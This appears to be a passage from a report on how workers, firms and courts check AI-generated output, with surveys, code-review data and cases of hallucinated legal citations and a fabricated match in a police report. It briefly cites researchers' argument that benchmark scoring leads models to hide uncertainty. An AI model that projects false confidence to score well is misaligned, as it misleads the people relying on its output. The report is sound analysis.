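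The company kept up by sending fewer changes through close review, not by reviewing each one faster. Among pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 hours before the increase. Late in the study, the company also began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer that route when a colleague's comments would take three days.

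### Why few reverts do not prove good checking

The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%. *Reverts*, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, though a manager might take these figures to mean that less human review had done no harm.

Checking can get worse without any rise in reverts. Suppose, for example, that 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60 of them, so 40 get through. Better AI then halves the number of faulty changes to 50, but hurried reviewers catch only 10, so 40 still get through. The share of faults that reviewers catch has fallen from 60% to 20%, but the company sees the same number of faults as before, so it doesn't know that it has lost most of the benefit of the better AI.

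Reverts also depend on somebody noticing the fault, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that heavier AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

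The researchers checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes afterwards. Within a week of merging such a change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The developers seem to have been busier in general, with little sign of extra repair work. A check over one or two weeks would miss a security hole that nobody finds for a year, or code that later developers struggle to understand.

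Other studies suggest that this company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI were reviewed by someone other than the person who wrote them. For pull requests with traces, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. A manager who saw only the average might impose a new rule on everyone when the problem lay with a few accounts.

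*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Changes from contributors with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. But people who do review AI-written code seem to do it carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. Reviewers may therefore neglect AI-written code mainly by skipping reviews, which a firm can count, rather than by reviewing carelessly, which is hard to detect.

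He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how closely, alongside any target for output. They also advise firms to decide in advance which changes may go through without human approval. The company in their study changed its review process because of the volume of work, so its experience does not show whether stricter rules after a serious AI fault would help.

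A firm that tightens its rules after such a fault could easily think the new rules worked even if they made no difference. Serious faults are rare, so an ordinary month will usually follow a bad one whatever the firm does. The firm could guard against this by first introducing the rules in half its teams, chosen at random.

### Finding the cause in everyday work

For months, the software reviewers had a growing queue and colleagues waiting for answers, pressures that participants in a ten-minute online experiment don't face. The share of developers' recorded activity that fell outside their normal hours also rose from 7% to 11%, although some of that increase just reflects the extra pull requests. In laboratory experiments on forcing people to answer first, or on rewarding accuracy, participants had time to do as the researchers asked, but a reviewer whose workload has doubled may skip the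 same steps.

Causes are harder to identify in everyday work because many things change at once. The study by He and colleagues could estimate how AI affected output because developers started using it at different times, and those who had not yet started served as a comparison group. It could not estimate the effect on review in the same way because everyone shared one queue. The Polish centres all introduced AI within three weeks of each other, just before the screening programme stopped. If two of them had started six months later, the researchers could have seen whether detection without AI fell there too.

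Nobody knew how many errors there were to find, except at the airport. An employer could plant a known number of errors in ordinary work, with the safeguards described above, and then reduce the workloads of some randomly chosen reviewers for a few weeks. If those reviewers catch more of the planted errors and reject no more of the correct drafts, the employer has good evidence that workload was causing the misses, and can weigh the measured improvement against the cost of hiring more reviewers.

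## What staff and managers report about checking and admitting AI use

Airports and software companies can look up who reviewed what, but most offices have no record of whether anyone checked an AI draft, so researchers and companies ask the people who use the drafts. Their answers can reveal reasons that a log wouldn't, such as a tight deadline or a fear of looking lazy. But the answers leave out errors that nobody noticed, as do doctors' ratings of AI-written notes.

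### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe three occasions when they had used it. Six of the seven authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, and about 72% of them were under 35. For each occasion, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

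Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the 936 usable examples. The odds of reporting it were half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI. If someone had a 60% chance of reporting it, a similar person who was one point more confident in the AI would have a chance of about 43%. But the odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task alone, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output.

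This fits the checking inequality. People who are confident in the AI expect few errors (a low p), and people who are confident in their own judgement expect to find its errors (a high d). But the pattern could have other causes. People who don't check rarely discover mistakes, so not checking could itself make them confident in the AI. The AI may also be very reliable at some tasks, such as correcting grammar, in which case people are right to be confident and check less. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation.

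Both measures in the correlation also rely on each participant's memory. Nobody watched the participants work or knew whether the AI's output was right. "Critical thinking" included much besides checking, such as setting a goal, rewording a prompt or adjusting the tone of an email, and some participants confused less effort with less critical thinking. The survey therefore can't show that confident people accepted more wrong outputs, or that they were worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

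The participants' own explanations are more useful. They gave these reasons for not thinking critically, or for finding it difficult:

| Reason | Participants who mentioned it, of 319 |
|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| They had difficulty getting the AI to improve its output | 72 |
| They had difficulty judging the output | 58 |
| The task was trivial | 55 |
| They lacked time | 44 |
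| The AI's output was only secondary to their goal | 14 |
| It was not part of their job | 11 |

People wrote these reasons in their own words, so others may have shared a reason without mentioning it. A course on AI errors might help some of the 83 who trusted the AI, but it would do little for someone who can't judge a translation because they don't speak the language, or who has no time to read it.

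The most common reason for being critical was fear of a bad result, which 116 participants mentioned. One was a pharmacist who used ChatGPT to help write professional development records. She double-checked them because a mistake could lead to her suspension.

### Why surveys disagree about how many people check

Several organisations have asked more directly about checking, and most of them sell related products or services. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reports a Censuswide survey of 2,000 UK workers commissioned by O'Reilly, which sells courses in technology and business skills. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* covers a survey of UK business leaders by GWI, which sells consumer research.

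The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a much larger academic survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The university worked on it with KPMG, an accounting firm that also sells advice on AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* gives the results for employees.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said about checking |
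|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly | UK workers | 24% verify an AI answer before acting on it |
| GWI | UK business leaders | 29% verify "most of the time", 31% occasionally, and 36% cross-check with another AI tool |
| Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries | 66% have used AI output without evaluating it |

The surveys measure different things. Someone who checks 95 of 100 outputs belongs to Melbourne's 66%, because she has used five without evaluating them. She might also tell O'Reilly that she verifies AI answers and GWI that she does so most of the time. GWI's three figures add up to 96%, so the leaders may have had to choose one answer. If so, a leader who chose "another AI tool" could not also say how often he verified outputs in other ways.

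TechRadar does not make clear whether O'Reilly's 24% refers to all workers or only to those who use AI. If it refers to all workers, the share of AI users who verify its answers depends on how many workers use AI. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, 32% use it for their job, which would mean that about 75% of users verify its answers. KPMG (2025) puts the figure at almost two-thirds of UK workers, which would mean that about 37% do.

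These percentages don't show how carefully people check. People may use "verification" to mean anything from rereading a paragraph to looking up every source. They also know they are supposed to check, so they may exaggerate how often they do.

A low rate of checking is not always a fault, since many tasks matter little. YouGov found that 60% of workers who use AI do "very little" of their job with it. Censuswide also surveyed 1,000 business decision-makers for the AI company UnlikelyAI. According to Onrec, UnlikelyAI concluded that mistrust of AI could be costing large UK businesses £29 billion a year, because employees spend so much time checking and redoing AI's work. UnlikelyAI, which publicised this cost of too much checking, sells AI, while the company that publicised too little checking sells training. Both could be right about different tasks, but neither survey could establish this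 without data on which outputs were wrong.

According to TechRadar, 39% of workers in O'Reilly's survey had acted on AI answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. ITPro reports that 56% of leaders in GWI's survey had based a major decision on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. If people stopped checking, they would discover fewer mistakes, so these figures could fall even as more errors got through.

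### Why training rates do not predict checking

Estimates of how many people have had AI training vary just as much. In O'Reilly's survey, 35% of workers had received no AI training or guidance in the past year, and only 16% had received training related to their role. KPMG reports that 73% of people in the UK have had no AI education or training. KPMG's figure covers the general public, including people who don't work, and a page of guidance from an employer might not count as education or training.

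Technology workers give a more positive account. IT Brief UK's *UK tech workers demand better AI training from employers* (2026) covers a survey of about 2,000 of them for La Fosse, a recruitment firm. In the survey, 87% said their employer offered some form of AI guidance, and 58% had received formal training. An employer comparing itself with others would therefore do better to use a survey of people in similar jobs.

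TechRadar quotes an O'Reilly executive who calls the lack of verification a training and trust problem and recommends role-specific training. The survey doesn't establish that such training would make people check more. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), people with AI training or education were almost twice as likely to trust and accept AI as people without it. Enthusiasts may be more likely to take courses, so the training may not have caused the trust. Still, the result is no reason to assume that trained staff are more sceptical. At BCG, the consultants who had the overview of GPT-4 also spent less time on the business case.

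### What researchers check in AI-written code

Asking people about one specific task gives a clearer picture than asking about their habits. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), a study from two universities and a US national laboratory, analysed 527 accounts by researchers who write code for their work, mostly at US universities. In a 2025 survey, each respondent had described one recent task for which they used AI and explained how they decided whether the output was acceptable.

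The table shows the most common checks and some rarer ones, as shares of the 506 accounts clear enough to classify. Some people used several checks.

| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph or other image it produced | 16.2% |
| Compared the result with a known or earlier one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
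| Had another person review it | 2.0% |
| Used a second AI tool | 0.4% |

Code can run without crashing and still be wrong. Suppose a researcher asks for code that merges two lists of patients, and the code drops everyone whose date of birth is missing. It will still run without any warning and produce a tidy table. A few researchers dealt with this kind of problem well. One made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out, and ran the code on those first.

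People adapted their checks to the task to some extent. Running the code was the only check in 31 of the 88 accounts of fixing a bug, but in only 7 of the 59 accounts of mathematical and scientific computing. Just running the code makes some sense when the aim is to get rid of an error message, although the repaired code can still give a wrong result. People who had asked for a graph often just looked at it, and one said they would probably accept it immediately. They would notice a missing label this way but might not notice that the graph showed the wrong data.

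These percentages are probably too low, because people answering an open question don't list everything they did. This may help explain why only 2 of the 506 accounts mention a second AI tool, compared with 36% of GWI's leaders. If GWI offered "another AI tool" as a ready-made answer, it would have reminded leaders of times they might otherwise have forgotten.

Asking several AI tools the same question doesn't necessarily check the answer. Glean, which sells AI software to companies, reports in *The UK’s AI policies are stronger than its verification habits* that 60% of UK workers surveyed had rerun a prompt in several tools because the first answer wasn't good enough. Some of these workers may have been looking for an answer they liked better, and tools that agree can share the same mistake.

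Researchers with more programming experience were more confident in their ability to evaluate the AI's output, but they reported much the same checks as beginners. Across all respondents, confidence in evaluating output was not reliably related to which checks people reported or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task.

A manager who asks "Are you sure this is right?" may therefore learn mostly how the employee feels about the AI and about themselves. "How did you check it?" is a better question, because the manager can work out from an answer like "I ran it and got no errors" what still needs checking.

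### What it costs to admit using AI

Colleagues can better choose what to check if they know where AI was used. Suppose a manager receives ten reports, two of them drafted by AI, and has time to examine only two closely for invented references. She can examine both AI drafts if staff tell her which they are, but if she has to pick two reports at random, each AI draft has only a one-in-five chance of being examined.

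According to Melbourne Business School, over half of employees have avoided revealing that they used AI and have presented AI-generated content as their own. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 44% of UK workers had automated some of their work with AI, often without their employer's knowledge. In a survey reported by HRreview, workers who use AI commonly feared being judged or seen as less competent.

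Experiments suggest that people who worry about admitting AI use have reason to. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested whether people trust someone less after that person admits using AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, from the University of Arizona, where both work. Trust consistently fell after the admission. The tasks ranged from communication and analysis to art, and the people who disclosed their AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

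Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust. People who liked technology and thought AI accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people see work done with AI as less legitimate, meaning less proper. Norms about AI at work are still developing, and they say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

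Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. This gives people a reason to be honest, but only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as an admission does, someone who cares only about their own standing will admit using AI only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. In most offices it is probably much lower, since a colleague can't easily prove that AI wrote a competent report.

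Employers may also be pushing people to use AI. Half of the employees in the Melbourne survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use it. Requiring them to disclose their AI use does not remove this pressure or the risk that they lose standing by doing so.

Schilke and Reimann studied trust in the person, not skill at finding errors in the work. A colleague who trusts the author less may check the references, or may reject more work, both sound and faulty, as Reviewer B did after the stern warning.

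The label "written with AI" also becomes less useful as more work carries it. At the software company where reviewers had twice as many changes to read, about 90% of changes eventually had an AI label, so reviewers could no longer use it to decide where to look first. A note about what a person has checked would be more informative. For example, an analyst might write, "AI drafted this. I checked the sales figures against the accounts but not the legal references." She may still lose some trust, but her colleague will know to start with the legal references.

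### Bad AI work and the reputation of its senders

People also lose standing when colleagues think they have passed on poor AI work. In 2025, researchers from the Stanford Social Media Lab and BetterUp Labs, part of a coaching company, surveyed 1,000 full-time US office workers about such work, which they call *workslop*. *How To Prevent AI Slop From Costing Your Business* (2026), an Upwork article published by Black Enterprise, reports the results. Upwork runs a marketplace for freelancers and recommends hiring them to help with AI quality.

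Nearly 40% of the workers said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated it made up more than 15% of the content they received at work. About half thought the colleagues who sent it were less capable, reliable and creative, and 42% thought they were less trustworthy.

These figures are based on recipients' impressions. Recipients often have to guess whether AI wrote a vague report, because people write vague reports too. They also can't count polished AI work with a hidden error, because they wouldn't recognise it as bad, and this kind of work is the most likely to cause harm unnoticed.

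Secrecy about AI use may help to sustain the penalty for disclosing it. If people admit using AI only when they have to, colleagues will hear about it mainly when something has gone wrong, while good work done with AI passes as the author's own. Colleagues could then reasonably conclude that AI produces bad work, which gives the next person another reason to say nothing. Senior staff could weaken this effect by disclosing their AI use when the work is good, since they can best withstand the loss of standing.

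### Time, second opinions and the manager's example

People in Lee and colleagues' survey described lack of time more directly than any other cultural barrier. One sales representative, who had to reach a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the results. Such answers may exaggerate the importance of time, because lack of time is a more respectable excuse than lack of interest. The code review records are stronger evidence, because they show the number of reviewers falling behind the amount of work.

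Other participants thought checking was someone else's job. A woman who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns left verification and rewriting to another part of her team. This works if the team knows about it, but if they assume she has already checked the facts, nobody will check them.

Staff may also be losing the informal check that colleagues provide. A colleague who hears about an AI tool's answer that a customer qualifies for a refund may know that the policy changed last week. Half of the employees in the Melbourne survey chose to use AI for some of their work instead of working with colleagues or supervisors. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* covers a survey by MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training. In that survey, 59% of workers said they asked colleagues for second opinions less often than before they used AI.

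Managers also influence staff by their own example. GWI's results suggest that many set a poor one, since only 29% of the leaders said they verified AI output most of the time. Staff who see a director paste an AI summary into a board paper may well conclude that checking is optional. The survey of leaders can't show whether they do, because it didn't cover how their staff check AI output.

The leaders also disagreed about who is responsible when a decision based on AI goes wrong. According to ITPro, 34% said responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output. An employee can't tell from such answers what consequences they would face for missing an error.

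Freedom to speak up could matter as much as time. A junior lawyer who can safely say "I haven't checked the cases in section three" gives someone else the chance to check them, while one who expects a reprimand will probably hand in the document without mentioning it. But if a survey found that people who feel free to speak up also report more checking, that result would have the same weakness as the correlation between confidence and critical thinking. Teams with light workloads and good managers might score well on both, even if speaking up had no effect on checking.

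To find out, a firm could choose half its teams at random and have their managers open each weekly meeting by describing an AI mistake they missed themselves, then asking what nobody has had time to check. The firm could compare how many planted errors the two groups catch and how many correct drafts they reject. The managers would also need the authority to move deadlines, because staff who admit they haven't checked something and still have to send it that afternoon will soon stop admitting it.

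## Failures on record in law, consulting and policing

Publicly reported failures, like survey answers, exclude errors that nobody noticed. But the apologies and official inquiries that follow often show which safeguards an organisation had and how they failed.

### A law firm with a policy, training and a second review

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. The motion relied on legal authorities that AI had made up or misquoted, as Wilbur reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (2026). It also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner pointed out the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

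Nine days after the filing, Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, apologised in a letter to the judge. He wrote that the firm had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" on AI but had not followed them in this case. A second review also failed, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint.

The motion's drafters and reviewers could have caught the invented cases by looking them up. Misquotations take longer to catch, because somebody has to compare the words with the original. Neither check requires expertise in AI. Invented citations had been notorious among lawyers for almost three years, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

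Two reviews offer much less protection if each reviewer counts on the other. Suppose a careful reviewer finds 80% of invented citations. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 4%. But if both relax and each finds only 40%, together they would miss 36%, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss. Whether or not this happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, a firm can reduce the risk by giving its reviewers different jobs. One could look up every cited case while the other judges the argument.

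The firm then rechecked its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm was considering changes to its training and review. More training would help lawyers who did not know how to check, but those who knew how and skipped the check would need more time, or a step that is hard to fake, such as pasting in the sentence from each case that supports the point.

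### Invented references in a government report

Deloitte's Australian firm gave a similar explanation for errors in a report to the government. The employment department had hired it for about A$440,000 to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) describe three references to academic works that do not exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

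The report came out in July 2025, and in August an academic who studies welfare raised the errors with a journalist. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released include the journalist's enquiry and a demand that Deloitte respond the same day. Deloitte eventually refunded more than A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract's original value.

Either Deloitte or the department could have looked up every reference before publication, since the task is dull but needs no expertise. The department had licensed the AI tool that Deloitte used, which was based on GPT-4o. But Business Insider's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund* notes that the July report did not mention AI, so the report's readers had no particular reason to suspect invented references.

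Deloitte's Australian chief executive wrote in *Apology* (2025), a letter to the head of the department, that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both firms therefore blamed a departure from their process rather than the process itself. They may be right, but the explanation is of little use until a firm knows how often its staff depart from the process. If they often do so without anything going wrong, the failure came from ordinary practice, and a reminder of the rules is unlikely to change that practice.

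### Drafts that no longer show doubt

Partners in law firms and consultancies supervise teams of junior staff and cannot check everything. According to the column in Mint, this works because juniors mostly know which parts of a draft they are unsure about and tell the partner, who concentrates on those parts. AI text gives the partner no such guidance if it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

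In a hypothetical case, a draft contains 100 statements about the law, five of them wrong, and the partner has time to check 20. If a junior wrote the draft and marked the 20 statements she was least sure of, and those include four of the five mistakes, the partner finds all four. If AI wrote the draft and nobody marked anything, the partner would find only one mistake on average by checking 20 statements at random, and would have to check about 80 to find four.

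The junior's doubts were useful because she doubted her wrong statements more often than her right ones, and she shared those doubts with the partner in her notes.

Language models can express doubt, so the column goes too far in claiming that AI is never uncertain. But this doubt helps a partner only if the doubtful passages are wrong more often than the rest. The column cites OpenAI researchers who argue that common tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty, because "I don't know" earns no points. The column gives no data on how well juniors' doubts used to match their mistakes. Surely some juniors were confident and wrong, and others hid their doubts to look competent.

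Firms can recover part of the signal by having a junior check the AI draft and mark whatever she cannot confirm. This uses up some of the time AI saved, and partners may be reluctant to pay for it. According to the column, a partner who catches three invented citations looks less productive in the short run than a faster partner whose missed errors may not surface for years.

### A football match that never took place

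In October 2025, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council advised Aston Villa to give no tickets to fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match the following month. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

In a written report to the group on 24 October, the police mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in November 2023 that never took place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that someone at the force told the police inspectorate, which he then headed, that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

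Anyone could have found the mistake by looking up West Ham's past fixtures. The force also had a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but some of the report's material had not gone through it. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

The invented match gave no information about how Maccabi's fans behave. But Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report, and nearly all of them overstated the disorder in Amsterdam or the fans' part in it. For example, the police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but Dutch police told the inspectors that members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal.

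Cooke concluded that the force had shown *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. Carelessness alone would probably have produced errors both for and against the ban. The pattern suggests that officers checked claims less closely when they supported the ban, much as clinicians may do with an AI output that confirms what they already suspected.

AI caused only some of the errors. The parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) also traces some of the claims about Amsterdam to Copilot. But the police's claim that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers seems to have been a human mistake. The chief constable called it a "professional assumption", and Dutch police said they had mentioned that number in connection with a match in Paris. Checking only AI output would have missed this mistake.

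The safety group could have been another safeguard. Its chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, but the committee found that the group accepted the recommendation on very little evidence and had to ask for more afterwards. The police responded with a longer document that contained more false claims. Similarly, the consultants who questioned GPT-4's advice mostly received more arguments for the same conclusion. The safety group would have learned more by checking a few of the claims against the official Dutch reports.

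Secrecy made the error harder to trace. The force had not authorised the use of Copilot, which may have given staff a reason not to mention it. Senior officers did not at first know that somebody had used it. The chief constable told MPs in December that the match had not come from an AI search, and in January that the force did not use AI. Six days later he corrected himself in writing.

### What the High Court asked of those in charge

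In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on two cases in which lawyers had cited fictitious authorities (*Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*, 2025). In the first, a legal challenge to a London council, the claimant's side had cited five such authorities. According to Regan's *The insider* (2025), there was no accepted explanation of where they came from.

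The judges decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers. But New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the judges also told law firm partners and the heads of chambers, the groups in which barristers practise, to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. In future such cases, the court will ask whether these leaders have done so.

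This puts some of the responsibility on the people who set deadlines and staffing, which the lawyer who signs a document often can't change. The word "effective" also sets a higher standard than having a policy. Sullivan & Cromwell had policies and training requirements and still filed invented citations. A firm could get better evidence of whether its measures work by rechecking every citation in a random sample of its filings and recording how many were wrong.

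### What the database of court cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had 1,333 entries in April 2026, up from around 90 a year earlier. By 10 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody relied on AI-hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Each entry is therefore a case that somebody detected, and some ended with only a warning. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US entries involve people without a lawyer and 587 involve a lawyer.

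The number of US entries that involve a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total will be about 465, or 2.2 times the 2025 total. This does not prove that lawyers have become more careless, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents they file or how many of those are properly checked. If lawyers filed three times as many in 2026 as in 2025, the share with a detected error fell by about a quarter. Judges and opponents may also have become more alert, which would raise the count even if the number of errors stayed the same.

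The entries also overrepresent errors that are easy to detect. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. An opponent can expose an invented case with one search, but has to read the judgment to notice a misrepresentation. Misrepresented cases may therefore make up a larger share of the errors in filings than of those in the database.

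Output from specialist tools still needs checking. Only 117 of the 587 entries name the AI tool, but roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers.

### Whether court sanctions deter

Courts have penalised lawyers, their firms and their clients:

| US case | Penalty | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | $5,000 | Two lawyers and their firm |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | $2,500 | The lawyer |
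| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before the court | The lawyers |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.* (2026) | Judgment against the defendant by default | The client |
| The same case | $38,878 in fees and costs | The lawyer |

Most of the database's US entries that involve a lawyer record no payment. Vaquill counts a payment in about 27% of them, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in about 20%.

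By the checking inequality, a fine of that size gives lawyers little reason to check. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee needs two hours, worth $600, to look up every case in a brief. Suppose also that one brief in 20 contains an invented case, and that the judge or the other side notices half of these. If every lawyer caught paid $3,000, checking would save the lawyer an average of only $75 per brief. Getting caught would have to cost $24,000 for the check to pay for itself.

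Damage to a lawyer's reputation, a suspension or the loss of a major client could each cost more than the typical fine. Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that the credibility of a lawyer who files such a brief is "in tatters", though some still win their cases on the merits.

Courts also consider how lawyers behave after someone points out an error. In *Mata*, the lawyers at first stood by the fake cases and submitted supposed copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also made up. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Such leniency encourages lawyers to admit errors quickly, which limits the harm, but it does not reward them for checking their work before they file it.

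A firm may avoid a penalty by showing that it had an AI policy. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 personally and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Sparing a firm that did what it could may be fair, but it also rewards firms for policies and training whether or not these lead to more checking.

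It is unclear whether sanctions deter lawyers. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison hoped that publicity about the first famous case would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) calls that hope naive. The rising number of cases seems to support his later view, but it might have risen faster without sanctions.

Penalties and warnings fail to stop some people. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, then cited false cases in two more documents after the court had demanded an explanation. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a party filed motions with invented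 cases even after the court had penalised it, mainly for other misconduct, and restricted its filings. But these examples cover only people who kept offending, since a lawyer who began checking citations because of a fine would not appear in the database again.

Courts could measure deterrence by having clerks look up every citation in a small random sample of filings each year. If the share of filings with invented cases fell faster in courts that had recently imposed heavy penalties, that would be some evidence that penalties deter lawyers. The sample would also show how common invented cases are.

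Courts don't fine lawyers for rejecting sound AI drafts, so sanctions could make lawyers avoid AI without making them better at judging its output. This is a bigger problem for disputed readings of real cases than for invented citations. A lawyer can find out for certain whether a case exists, but a nervous lawyer who is unsure about a reading may delete a good argument to be safe.

### What incident records can and cannot show

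The failure at Sullivan & Cromwell proves that a policy, training requirements and a second review can all fail on the same document, but not that they are useless. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 large firms have an AI policy, and that a policy halves the yearly chance of a public failure, from 10% to 5%. In a year, the firms with a policy would have about 45 failures and the firms without one about 10. Firms with a policy would account for more than four in five failures, even though the policy halved their risk.

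Incidents also come to light more often in some professions than in others. Court filings are public, and opponents gain by finding mistakes in them. A consultant's report to a private company may have only a few readers, with no reason to check the footnotes. The large number of legal cases is therefore poor evidence that lawyers check their work less than consultants do.

Short accounts of an incident can also get the cause wrong. According to OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an international register of AI incidents, false information in the police report led to the ban on Maccabi's fans. But the safety group had advised the ban on 16 October, eight days before the report with the invented match. The police had made other false claims in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, and the Home Affairs Committee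 understands that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. The invented match therefore did not cause the ban, though AI may have contributed to it through the letter.

The records also include only cases where people accepted faulty AI output. Nobody reports a lawyer who spends a day rewriting a correct AI draft, or a police force that discards an accurate AI summary. An employer who learns only from public failures will therefore find reasons to reject more AI output but none to accept more.

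## What regulators and professional bodies require of employers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has required employers to see that their staff know enough about AI. In July 2026 the EU weakened this duty and postponed stricter rules on human oversight until at least December 2027. Professional bodies in law, audit and medicine have their own guidance. Nearly all of these rules concern what an employer provides, such as training or a competent supervisor, and hardly any require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

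### Training under the EU AI Act

The Act divides duties between *providers* and *deployers*. Providers develop AI systems and market them or put them into service under their own name, while deployers use AI systems for professional purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A clinic that buys a tool for drafting replies to patients is a deployer.

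The original Article 4 of the EU AI Act, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as far as they could. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Employers now have to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and where they will use the system. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

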